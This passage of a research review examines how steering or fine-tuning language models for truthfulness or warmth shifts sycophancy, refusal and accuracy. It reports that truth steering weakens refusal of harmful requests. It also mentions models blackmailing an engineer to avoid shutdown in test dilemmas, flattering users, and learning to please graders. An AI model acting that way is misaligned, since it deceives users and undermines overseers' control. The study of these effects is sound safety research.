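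Model size is a weaker explanation, because Vennemeyer and colleagues also got selective results in Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as Buchan's model and closely related to it. Steering changed sycophantic agreement by 7.1 points on average and the most affected other behaviour by only 0.6.

Intervening can be safer in some models than in others of similar size. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used probes to detect where a reasoning model commits to an answer. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, sycophantic commitments were 13.5 points easier to detect than correct ones, but in the other models the gap was only 3.1 to 6.3 points. A detection threshold that works for the first model could lead a developer to suppress correct reasoning in the others.

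Whether steering raises or lowers sycophancy may matter most in practice. The cleanest results come from raising sycophantic agreement from about 0% on simple facts that the model answers confidently, but developers want to lower it. On questions based on TruthfulQA, where the model already agreed with a good deal of misinformation, Vennemeyer and colleagues found only a moderate effect, with a selectivity of 4.5. Buchan greatly reduced sycophancy, but mostly on matters of taste, where there are no true claims for the model to keep agreeing with. A vector that relies on truth as a counterweight may not have that counterweight on such questions.

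## Whether making a model more truthful changes what it will help with

So far, agreement and willingness to update have mostly served as proxies for helpfulness. Two other proxies are compliance with requests and general usefulness. Steering a model toward the truth might make it answer requests it used to refuse, or make it worse at ordinary tasks. Either could happen because truthfulness and helpfulness rely on the same internal representations, or just because a large change to a model's activations disrupts its behavior in general.

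### A direction for being the assistant

The obvious test would be to compare a truth direction with a helpfulness direction, if models have one. The nearest candidate comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. They then computed

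Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average activation of the characters

The team found a similar direction without singling out the assistant. The main axis along which the characters differed ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

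Part of the axis also exists before post-training. The team took the axis from assistant models and used it to steer base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered toward the assistant end, the base models wrote more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, or described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful.

It would still be a stretch to call this a helpfulness direction, because a difference in means also captures the other ways an assistant differs from a ghost, such as being an AI, staying calm and avoiding harm. In Qwen, the traits most aligned with the assistant end included "transparent" and "grounded", so the axis may also reflect some honesty. Lu and colleagues did not test whether steering along it makes a model more honest.

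They did test whether it affects usefulness. Their method, activation capping, pushes the model toward the assistant end only when it has drifted too far away:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest score allowed. If τ is 3, the formula adds 2v to an activation that scores 1 and leaves one that scores 5 unchanged. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that ask the model to play a harmful character, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the value of τ partly for their results on these same tests, so the true loss may be somewhat larger.

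In one case study of sycophancy, a simulated user comes to believe that they are awakening Qwen and mentions that their family is worried. Qwen tells the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." In a replay with capping, the model hedged instead. Capping pushes the model toward its helpful persona, which should have made the flattery worse if sycophancy were simply too much helpfulness. This is only one conversation, though, and it was chosen to illustrate the method.

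### Helpful by default

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* examines which of 53 traits steering can add to Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored how strongly the replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100. A trait counts as natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points with it. It counts as steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points.

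All nine task-related traits, such as resourceful, collaborative and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss, compared with 21.4 and 11.3 for general personality and style traits. The five traits that steering raised most included hallucination in Qwen and sycophancy in gpt-oss.

The study concludes that task-oriented behaviour is a default mode rather than a separate dimension that steering can turn up. But a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points on the scale, however good its steering vector is, so the study could have reached this conclusion even if helpfulness had its own direction. The experiments also only tried to increase traits. Testing whether helpfulness has a direction would require steering against it and checking whether the model becomes less helpful.

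The traits relevant to therapists are more informative. Both models showed empathy, trustworthiness and epistemic humility (admitting the limits of what one knows) by default, so warmth and candour can coexist without steering. Neither model validated excessively by default, and in gpt-oss this was among the traits that steering raised most. This fits the idea that flattery is different from a lot of ordinary warmth. However, gpt-oss judged all the replies, including its own. Also, without a comparison using random vectors, we can't tell how much of each gain is specific to the trait.

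### Steering toward truth and complying with harmful requests

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested whether making Llama-3-8B more truthful changes how often it complies with harmful requests. They first tried two existing methods for improving truthfulness, and both made the model comply with more harmful requests. One of these methods was Inference-Time Intervention, which Genadi and colleagues compared with steering against yielding.

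The team then built a truthfulness direction of their own. They trained a small add-on to the model's weights that made it give wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA. The add-on changes activations along a single direction, so applying it in reverse steers the model toward truth. AdvBench and StrongReject are two collections of harmful requests:

| Strength of steering toward truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Compliance on AdvBench | Compliance on StrongReject |
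|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (toward falsehood) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A small steering step seems safe mainly because it has so little effect. At strength 2, the model still refuses nearly all harmful requests, but its accuracy is only 1.2 points higher than without steering, a gain of at most about ten of TruthfulQA's roughly 800 questions. At strength 1, accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy doesn't clearly improve until strength 3, where the model already complies with 28% to 41% of harmful requests.

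The large steps may also have damaged the model. Some steered replies open with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited to talk about", which looks like the start of a refusal run together with the start of an acceptance. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test general abilities at these strengths, or compare their direction with a random one of the same size. But accuracy nearly doubled, which would not be expected if the steps had only damaged the model.

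It is less clear whether the direction represents truth. The paper illustrates the trade-off with a question about whether one racial group commits more crime than another. The ordinary model refuses to answer, while the "truthful" one lists crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model almost certainly made them up. The direction might partly represent a willingness to give a specific answer. If so, it would make the model more compliant, and possibly more accurate on TruthfulQA, without making it more honest.

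### Shared heads, or a shared answer format

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the trade-off to attention heads that affect both hallucination and refusal. To find them, they disabled one head at a time and measured how far the log-probability of a right and a wrong answer fell:

influence of a head = fall for the wrong answer − fall for the right answer

If disabling a head lowers the wrong answer's score by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.2, its influence is 0.3, so it was pushing the model toward the wrong answer. The team measured influence on refusal the same way, comparing a refusal with a harmful reply. They report a notable overlap between the heads that matter for hallucination and those that matter for refusal, and find that steering toward truth weakens both groups.

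The team does not compare the overlap with what chance would produce. They also looked for refusal heads using only the 157 harmful requests on which their truthfulness steering had already worked, which favours heads that the steering affects. The answer format may explain some of the overlap too. In both tests, the model chose between two options by answering A or B, so heads that help it pick a letter would matter in both. Similarly, heads that prepare a verdict could explain some of the overlap that Pandey found between sycophancy and judging facts.

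Intervening on the 20 most important shared heads made the model comply with more harmful requests, so these heads also matter for refusal in ordinary replies. The team did not report whether the same intervention changed truthfulness, which would have tested sharing more directly. Even if the overlap in Llama-3-8B is real, it might not exist in the base version, since Du and colleagues found that post-training changes the refusal direction far more than the truth direction.

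### Protecting refusal during training

If refusal and hallucination use the same heads, fine-tuning on harmless material could accidentally weaken refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues designed a training method to prevent this. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the shared heads that are linked to refusal but not to hallucination. Each step of fine-tuning moves the model's weights in the direction that most reduces error. Before each step, the method removes the part of that direction that overlaps with the refusal features, using the same projection that makes steering vectors perpendicular.

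The team trained Llama-3-8B on questions about common sense, with these results:

| Training | Average on seven tasks | Compliance on AdvBench | Compliance on StrongReject | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary add-on training | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 33.2% |
| Refusal features protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 36.5% |

TruthfulQA scores are higher here than in the steering experiment because the model chose from listed answers. Protecting the refusal features lowered average performance by about a point, and the model refused at least as often as before training. The paper emphasises a 19-point gain over a simpler form of fine-tuning, but that baseline's seven scores average 68.7%, not the reported 56.2%.

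A harder test gives better evidence that the choice of features matters. The team added harmful requests and replies that fulfilled them, in an amount equal to about a tenth of the training data. The model complied with 55% of AdvBench requests after ordinary training, 40% after training with random features protected, and 4% after training with the refusal features protected.

A model can therefore learn a task and keep its refusal behavior intact, at least in the case of this model and Qwen2.5-7B, where the team found a similar pattern. But the training data was about common sense, and TruthfulQA accuracy rose by less than two points. The trade-off appeared when the team steered toward truth, and they did not repeat that experiment while protecting refusal.

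### Side effects across nine perspectives

One model and one pair of behaviours can't show whether truthfulness and refusal are linked in general. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured side effects much more widely. They tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and scored each steered model on nine perspectives:

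- refusal of harmful requests
- hallucination that contradicts a supplied text, and hallucination that invents facts
- explicit and implicit bias
- social behaviours, which include sycophancy
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether the model distorts an opinion when asked to reword it
- normative judgement, meaning moral and political questions

They steered the models to hallucinate less, to show less bias or to refuse less, and calculated the side effects as

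entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

The average covers all the datasets outside the target perspective. Squaring gives large changes more weight. If three scores change by 1, 1 and 10 points, entanglement is 5.8, although the average change is 4. Squaring also hides the sign, so the team separately calculated how much of each effect was harmful. These are the averages for the three models, in percentage points and without the political questions:

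| Side effect on | Steering against hallucination | Share harmful | Weakening refusal | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.8 | 70% | (target) | |
| Hallucination | (target) | | 3.2 | 72% |
| Social behaviours | 4.2 | 62% | 12.9 | 99% |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 61% | 6.6 | 30% |
| Bias | 2.9 | 83% | 2.8 | 88% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% | 0.9 | 93% |
| Normative judgement | 6.9 | 90% | 9.7 | 92% |

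Siu and colleagues found that steering against hallucination hardly changed refusal, which seems to contradict Mahmoud and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Siu and colleagues limited the strength of their steering by discarding any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Their steering also reduced some kinds of hallucination very little, so there was less of an effect that could change refusal. Finally, they used hallucination to mean contradicting a text or inventing facts, whereas TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions.

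Results from steering without the strength limit support this explanation. In one variant, the team removed the limit but steered only when a prompt resembled the target data. Llama-3.1-8B, when steered against contradictions this way, complied with some harmful requests. So in both studies, strong enough steering against false answers could weaken refusal.

Weakening refusal affected social behaviours much more, nearly all for the worse, and sycophancy increased significantly. So making these models more compliant also tends to make them more sycophantic. A language model scored the replies for sycophancy, and Siu and colleagues treat these results as trends rather than precise measurements.

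Epistemic integrity mostly improved, but this may not be a gain in truthfulness. Half of the measure concerns rewording opinions, and a model that rewrites a contentious opinion as asked, without softening it, scores better on that half because it is more compliant. TruthfulQA would have to be scored separately to show whether models become more truthful when they refuse less, which would be the reverse of the result from Mahmoud and colleagues.

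General damage to the model is a poor explanation for these side effects, since reasoning scores changed by only about a point. A universal link between particular traits doesn't fit well either, because steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models may represent many features in overlapping directions, so that steering along one also changes others, but they say their data can't confirm this.

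### How gains and losses grow with the size of the push

The strength of the intervention matters in all these results, and *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how. The paper measures alignment as the probability of a desired reply minus the probability of an undesired one, so it runs from −1 to 1. It measures helpfulness as the probability of answering a question correctly, which is closer to truthfulness than to compliance but is a reasonable measure of general usefulness on questions that have a right answer.

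For a push of strength r, the theory gives a minimum for alignment and a maximum for usefulness:

alignment ≥ tanh(ar + artanh B)

usefulness ≤ P / (P + (1 − P) × k × (1 + b²r²/2))

B and P are alignment and usefulness without steering. The constant a reflects how well the vector separates desired from undesired replies, and b reflects how much noise steering adds to other answers. The constant k, between 0 and 1, reflects how tight the second limit is.

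The two formulas differ because the push affects each kind of question differently. On the target behaviour, each unit of push raises the log-odds of a desired reply by a similar amount, so alignment at first rises roughly in a straight line. On an unrelated question, the push is random with respect to the answers, so it might raise one wrong answer's score by x and lower another's by x. Probabilities depend on the exponential of the score, so the combined weight of these two answers changes from 2 to eˣ + e⁻ˣ. When x is small, this is about 2 + x², so wrong answers gain only slightly overall.

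Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and k = 1, in a model that starts with an alignment of −0.5 and answers 80% of questions correctly:

| Strength of push | Minimum alignment | Maximum usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 73% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 57% |

A moderate push therefore gets most of the benefit with little loss of helpfulness. The second formula is less strict than this table suggests, because Wolf and colleagues found k to be 0.5 or less. With k = 0.25, the maximum stays above the original 80% until the strength reaches about 4.9, so the theorem does not prove that a smaller push does any harm.

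The team tested the theory on Llama 2 13B by steering its base and chat versions on harmfulness and racism. Alignment followed the predicted S-shaped curve. Accuracy on exam questions was highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger, and coding showed the same pattern. At a strength of 2.5, steering had reversed the model's behaviour with only a modest loss of accuracy. However, the researchers chose the constants to fit the curves. When they estimated one constant, a, directly from activations, they got 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 3 from the fit, so the tests support the shape of the curves better than their exact size.

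Later results fit the theory only in part, although none of these studies was designed to test it. Siu and colleagues found that removing their limit on strength often more than doubled the side effects, and Lu and colleagues avoided a measurable loss by pushing only when the model had drifted. Both results favour small pushes. But *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that in both models tested, some vectors for writing style produced little of the intended style, incoherent text, or both. The theory predicts a gain only when the vector separates the desired replies from the others, which some vectors evidently fail to do.

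The theory also helps to interpret the jump in harmful compliance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. When a behaviour starts near 0%, a steady rise in its log-odds barely changes its rate at first, then increases it sharply. A straight line in log-odds from 0.8% at strength 0 to 74.8% at strength 5 would pass through about 8%, 22% and 48% at strengths 2, 3 and 4. The AdvBench figures were 2%, 28% and 69%, which is steeper but not very different. So a low rate of harmful compliance after a small push is weak evidence that the push did not affect refusal, and a developer would do better to check how far the log-odds of refusing have moved.

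The theory assumes that steering is random with respect to everything except its target. Under that assumption, steering either way harms an unrelated ability, but hardly at all when the steering is weak. If two behaviours share a direction, even weak steering should produce a side effect, and reversing the steering should reverse it. On AdvBench, compliance rose steadily from 0.2% to 2.2% as steering went from −1 to 2, as sharing would predict. But that is a rise from about one request to eleven out of roughly 500, and on StrongReject compliance did not change at all between −1 and 1. Measuring the probability of refusal on each request, instead of counting the requests the model complies with, would show whether weak steering really changes compliance.

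## Whether training for one trait predictably shifts the other

Steering is mostly a research tool. Developers shape an assistant by training it, so they need to know whether training for one trait, such as warmth, will also make the model less truthful. For a small enough change, calculus can be used to predict this effect, which depends on more than the cosine between the two traits' activation directions.

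### What a small training step does

Let A and B be scores for two traits, such as the average warmth of a model's replies and their average accuracy. Both depend on the weights. The gradient ∇A lists how fast A rises as each weight increases. A training step that raises A moves the weights a small distance along ∇A, and to a first approximation B then changes by

change in B ≈ η (∇A · ∇B)

where η is the step size. B rises if the dot product is positive and falls if it is negative.

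Suppose a model has only two weights, with ∇A = (2, 1) and ∇B = (−1, 1). The dot product is −1. With η = 0.1, training for A raises A by about 0.5 and lowers B by 0.1, while training for B raises B by about 0.2 and lowers A by 0.1. B therefore falls by about 0.2 points for each point gained in A by training for A, but A falls by about 0.5 points for each point gained in B by training for B.

Ong and colleagues found that steering lacks this symmetry. If, from the same starting weights, training for one trait increased the other but training for the other decreased the first, the likely reasons would be that the steps were too large for the approximation to hold or that the training examples affected something besides the intended trait.

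To see why activation directions don't settle the matter, take one layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix. Trait A is the layer's output along a direction u, on prompts with input x_A. Trait B is the output along v, on prompts with input x_B. Then

∇A · ∇B = (u · v) × (x_A · x_B)

If u and v have length 1, the first factor is their cosine. The second depends on how similar the layer's inputs are for the two sets of prompts. If those inputs are perpendicular, training for one trait has no effect on the other, even when the cosine between their directions is 0.6. If the second factor is negative, training for one trait lowers the other even though their directions are aligned.

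Training for one trait can shift the other even when their directions are perpendicular at the output. For a weight matrix one layer further back, the first factor becomes (W₂ᵀu) · (W₂ᵀv), where W₂ is the later layer's matrix. If u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and W₂ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then W₂ᵀu = (1, 1) and W₂ᵀv = (0, 1), and their dot product is 1. Training the earlier layer for A therefore raises B. The full dot product adds up terms like these from every weight matrix, and in a real model the nonlinear parts make the terms vary from prompt to prompt.

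Two practical details also complicate the rule. Fine-tuning often changes only a small add-on to the weights. Only the gradients for the add-on matter then, so the same examples can have different side effects under different training methods. When developers train on sample replies, they follow the gradient that makes those replies more probable, which is not quite ∇A. Replies written to be warm have other features in common, and the model learns those too.

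### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, directly tested whether training models to be warmer affects their accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make the 3,667 replies warmer without changing their meaning or factual accuracy. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. To check warmth, they measured how much more probable a model's replies were after phrases like "My friend said" than after ones like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

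The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on MASK benchmark prompts about disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was about 60%.

The researchers also added a sentence or two to each question, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong guess at the answer. The gap between the warm and original models then changed:

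| What the user added | Extra errors in the warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much is at stake | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

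The 11-point increase in errors when users state wrong beliefs also overstates the growth in sycophancy. Warmth training raised the error rate by 6.8 points even when the user expressed no belief, so only about 4 points depend on the user's mistake. Those 4 points are sycophantic agreement, because they come from questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. The rest is a loss of truthfulness that occurs even without a false claim to agree with.

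General damage from the training probably doesn't explain the added errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so training can evidently change warmth a lot and compliance very little, though both are stand-ins for helpfulness. The warm replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

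In the most useful control, cold training, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with direct, concise and unemotional replies. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout. Training on rewritten replies therefore doesn't reduce accuracy by itself. The control was slightly uneven for GPT-4o, which needed a lower learning rate for cold training because it was less stable.

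Under the first-order rule, a step in exactly the opposite direction should raise accuracy by about as much as warmth training lowered it. After training on cold replies, only Llama-70B clearly improved, while Qwen and GPT-4o stayed near their original error rates. The original models may already have been close to as cold as they could get, with little accuracy left to gain. Two passes through the training data may also be too large a step for the rule to hold, or the cold replies may differ from the warm ones in more than warmth.

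### Why warmth might cost accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, so their results fit several explanations. One is that warmth and deference share a representation, and the weights that produce warmth also make a model defer to the user. If so, warmth training should move a model's activations along a sycophancy direction even on questions where the user has no opinion. Comparing the original and warm versions of one open model would test this without new training.

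The researchers suggest that warmth and softened truths go together in human writing. People tell white lies to protect a relationship, and the raters who compare answers during post-training may reward warmth over correctness. A model trained on this writing and these ratings could represent warmth and deference separately but still learn that one predicts the other.

This could even explain the extra mistakes on plain trivia, where the model has nobody to placate. The measure of warmth contrasts friends and mentors with strangers and examiners. In ordinary text, a friend is probably a less precise source on medical questions than an examiner, so a model that writes more like a friend might also answer less precisely.

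The training replies themselves may also be a cause. The researchers' definition of warmth included validating language, which is close to sycophancy, and GPT-4o may have softened or dropped some corrections when it rewrote the replies. The team compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, but if 2% of the replies (about 73) had this flaw, a sample of 50 would include none of them more than a third of the time.

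Removing the flawed replies might not have helped much. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that a Gemini model picked up from sample replies written by another model. For two of the traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the replies removed the trait, but leaving the prompts out did not. Something in the replies taught the model the trait even when no single example obviously showed it. The warm models could have picked up GPT-4o's habits in a similar way.

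Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar effect without training, so flawed training replies can't be the whole explanation. When they put the same warmth instructions in the prompt, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 points in Llama-70B on questions that included a user's wrong belief. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with training, but it shows that the original models already have some link between warmth and error. Training on warm replies could strengthen that link or add a new one.

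The most informative next experiment would be to train on different examples. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. If the model stayed accurate, the earlier loss of accuracy would have come from the content of the original warm examples. If accuracy still fell, a shared representation would look much more likely.

### Agreeable characters in thirteen models

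A model can also become warmer by playing a warm character. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 open models (0.6 to 20 billion parameters) descriptions of 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated every character on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then played each character while replying to 4,950 prompts in which a user gives an opinion and asks for agreement.

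Nine models agreed with users more often when playing more agreeable characters, with correlations ranging from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Three other models showed a negative correlation, the strongest being −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, whichever character it played.

The correlations say little about how large the effect is. In Llama, sycophancy varied between characters with a standard deviation of 8 points, so a character one standard deviation more agreeable than average would agree about 7 points more often. Yet Llama agreed 36% of the time as a plain assistant and only 5% on average when playing a character. Taking on almost any character reduced agreement far more than an agreeable personality increased it. In most of the other models, too, the average character agreed with users less than the plain assistant did. (The abstract's largest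 effect size, 2.33, is also well above the maximum of 1.28 in the paper's own tables.)

Despite the title, the study measures agreement with opinions, many of which are neither true nor false. Agreeableness also includes cooperation and conflict avoidance, so some correlation with agreement is almost guaranteed. The results suggest that models have learned the human association between a pleasant personality and going along with others. They provide much weaker evidence that pleasant characters misstate facts, and they provide no evidence about training.

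### Rewards that never mention sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this as a case where changing a chatbot's personality had the kind of side effect they measured. In early May, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes made together, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies.

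Nobody had to reward flattery on purpose for this to happen. It was enough that flattering replies tended to get better ratings. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to describe such side effects:

change in a trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly a reply shows the trait, and ω is the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's replies agree with the user, and a step multiplies the probability of those replies by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so agreement rises from 50% to 60%. The full equation has a second term for changes in a reply's score during training, which is zero when the score depends only on the reply's text. Unlike the gradient rule, the equation is exact for a step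 of any size.

Soubki and colleagues tested how training affects sycophancy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then measured how much the model followed suggestions that were always wrong.

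The models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion when the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, but the suggestions had almost no influence by the end when only 10% or 25% of them had been right.

One can predict this split before training. If a suggestion is right half the time, the suggested option has a 50% chance of being correct, while each of the other three has about 17%. A model that can't do the sum does much better by following the suggestion. At 25% all four options are equally good, and at 10% the suggested one is the least likely to be correct. Deference grew only when following the suggestion would help a model that was bad at arithmetic.

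It is debatable whether that counts as sycophancy, since it is sensible to trust a more reliable source. That fits the updating view. But rewarding the models for correctness did not teach them when to stop deferring, and a developer who tracked only their accuracy would have missed the problem.

The predicted and measured changes in sycophancy differed by less than 0.033 on a scale where 1 is complete influence. But calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the step, so the equation can only attribute a change that has already happened. The researchers describe it as accounting rather than forecasting.

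A second experiment came closer to predicting the effects of training, though it predicted only the direction of each feature's change, not the size. In Qwen3.5-2B, the team picked 15 internal features by how their strength correlated with reward before training, then trained the model on arithmetic word problems. Features with a positive correlation generally grew, those with a negative one generally shrank, and those with almost no correlation changed little. The changes levelled off after three to five of the 20 training steps, even though accuracy kept improving.

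### How far a trained trait spreads

The opposite worry is that a trained trait may not spread at all. A developer might train a model to be candid in one kind of conversation and find that it still flatters users in another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to prevent Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where they might, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The dilemmas test conduct in general rather than honesty or helpfulness in particular, but the results are some of the best evidence on what makes training carry over.

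Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and showed the assistant behaving well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Yet training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

Another dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to roughly 1%, the same as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model had the best overall score in the audits. So how closely training examples resemble the test is a poor guide to how well the training generalizes.

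Although giving advice is a form of helpfulness, the model's ethics improved because of the reasoning added to the advice in a final rewriting step, which was meant to bring it closer to Anthropic's written principles for Claude. When the model was trained on ordinarily helpful replies to the same kinds of dilemmas, without that step, its misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

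An OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, offers similar evidence. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations and rewarded the model for showing 15 traits in them, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty and fairness. Compared with ordinary training on the same computing budget, this improved scores on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, including honesty on MASK. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. A version that used only health conversations also improved scores on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including some on cheating at coding tasks.

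The team then used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. This brought no significant improvement over ordinary training on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the 15 traits significantly improved results on seven of the ten.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether training for helpfulness shifts honesty, and it suggests little effect. But only one of the ten evaluations, on deception about images, clearly measures honesty. The model had also received a lot of ordinary training, so an extra reward for helpfulness may have changed its behaviour too little to cause side effects.

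In the other direction, training for the 15 traits slightly reduced compliance. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where refusing is often appropriate. Instruction following did not get worse. Because the team rewarded all the traits together, the rise in refusals may come from caution rather than truthfulness.

The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only prompts that both models answered, so refusals don't explain the gains. *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) replicated the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

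The variety of training tasks also affects which traits generalise. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, compares behaviour that suits one task with reasoning about what will earn reward, which can succeed on many tasks. As the training tasks become more diverse, reasoning about reward can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. If that holds for real models, diverse training could spread a habit of pleasing graders as readily as it spreads honesty. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such training pressures, so that researchers can compare and test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about them.

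### Predicting the sign and predicting the size

Predicting whether training for one trait will raise or lower the other is much easier than predicting by how much. After a small training step, the other trait rises if the angle between the two traits' gradients is less than 90 degrees and falls if it is more. The size of the shift also depends on how long the gradients are and how they change as training continues.

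The covariance makes the difference clearer, because one can write it as a product:

Cov(ω, s) = correlation × spread of ω × spread of s

Both spreads are positive or zero, so the correlation alone determines the sign. A yes-or-no trait has a spread of 0.5 if it appears in half of all replies, but only about 0.1 if it appears in 1% of them. With the same correlation and the same spread of ω, the rarer trait shifts a fifth as much in the first step. A rare form of flattery could therefore look unaffected early in training and then increase faster as it becomes more common. A trait that never occurs has zero spread, so it can't increase this way.

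The direction of the effect is fairly consistent in the warmth study, where accuracy fell on average in all five models and on all four sets of questions. Other results are less consistent. Four of the 13 role-playing models showed no positive link between agreeableness and sycophancy. Ma and colleagues found that training models not to yield made them update less on evidence in some cases but not in others.

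Whether training for one trait strengthens or weakens the other can even depend on the model's starting point. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about how an assistant should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on the content of the documents. The gradients in the first-order rule depend on the current weights, so the same examples can affect two models differently. Post-training also appears to change how close sycophantic lying is to other falsehoods, at least in Llama models, so a forecast made on a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it.

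The sizes of the effects vary far more. In the arithmetic experiment, training with suggestions that were right 50%, 75% or 90% of the time led to almost complete deference in every case. Warmth training's effect on errors was more than twice as large with users who said they were sad as with users who deferred to the model, so a single estimate of that effect would be badly wrong for one of those groups.

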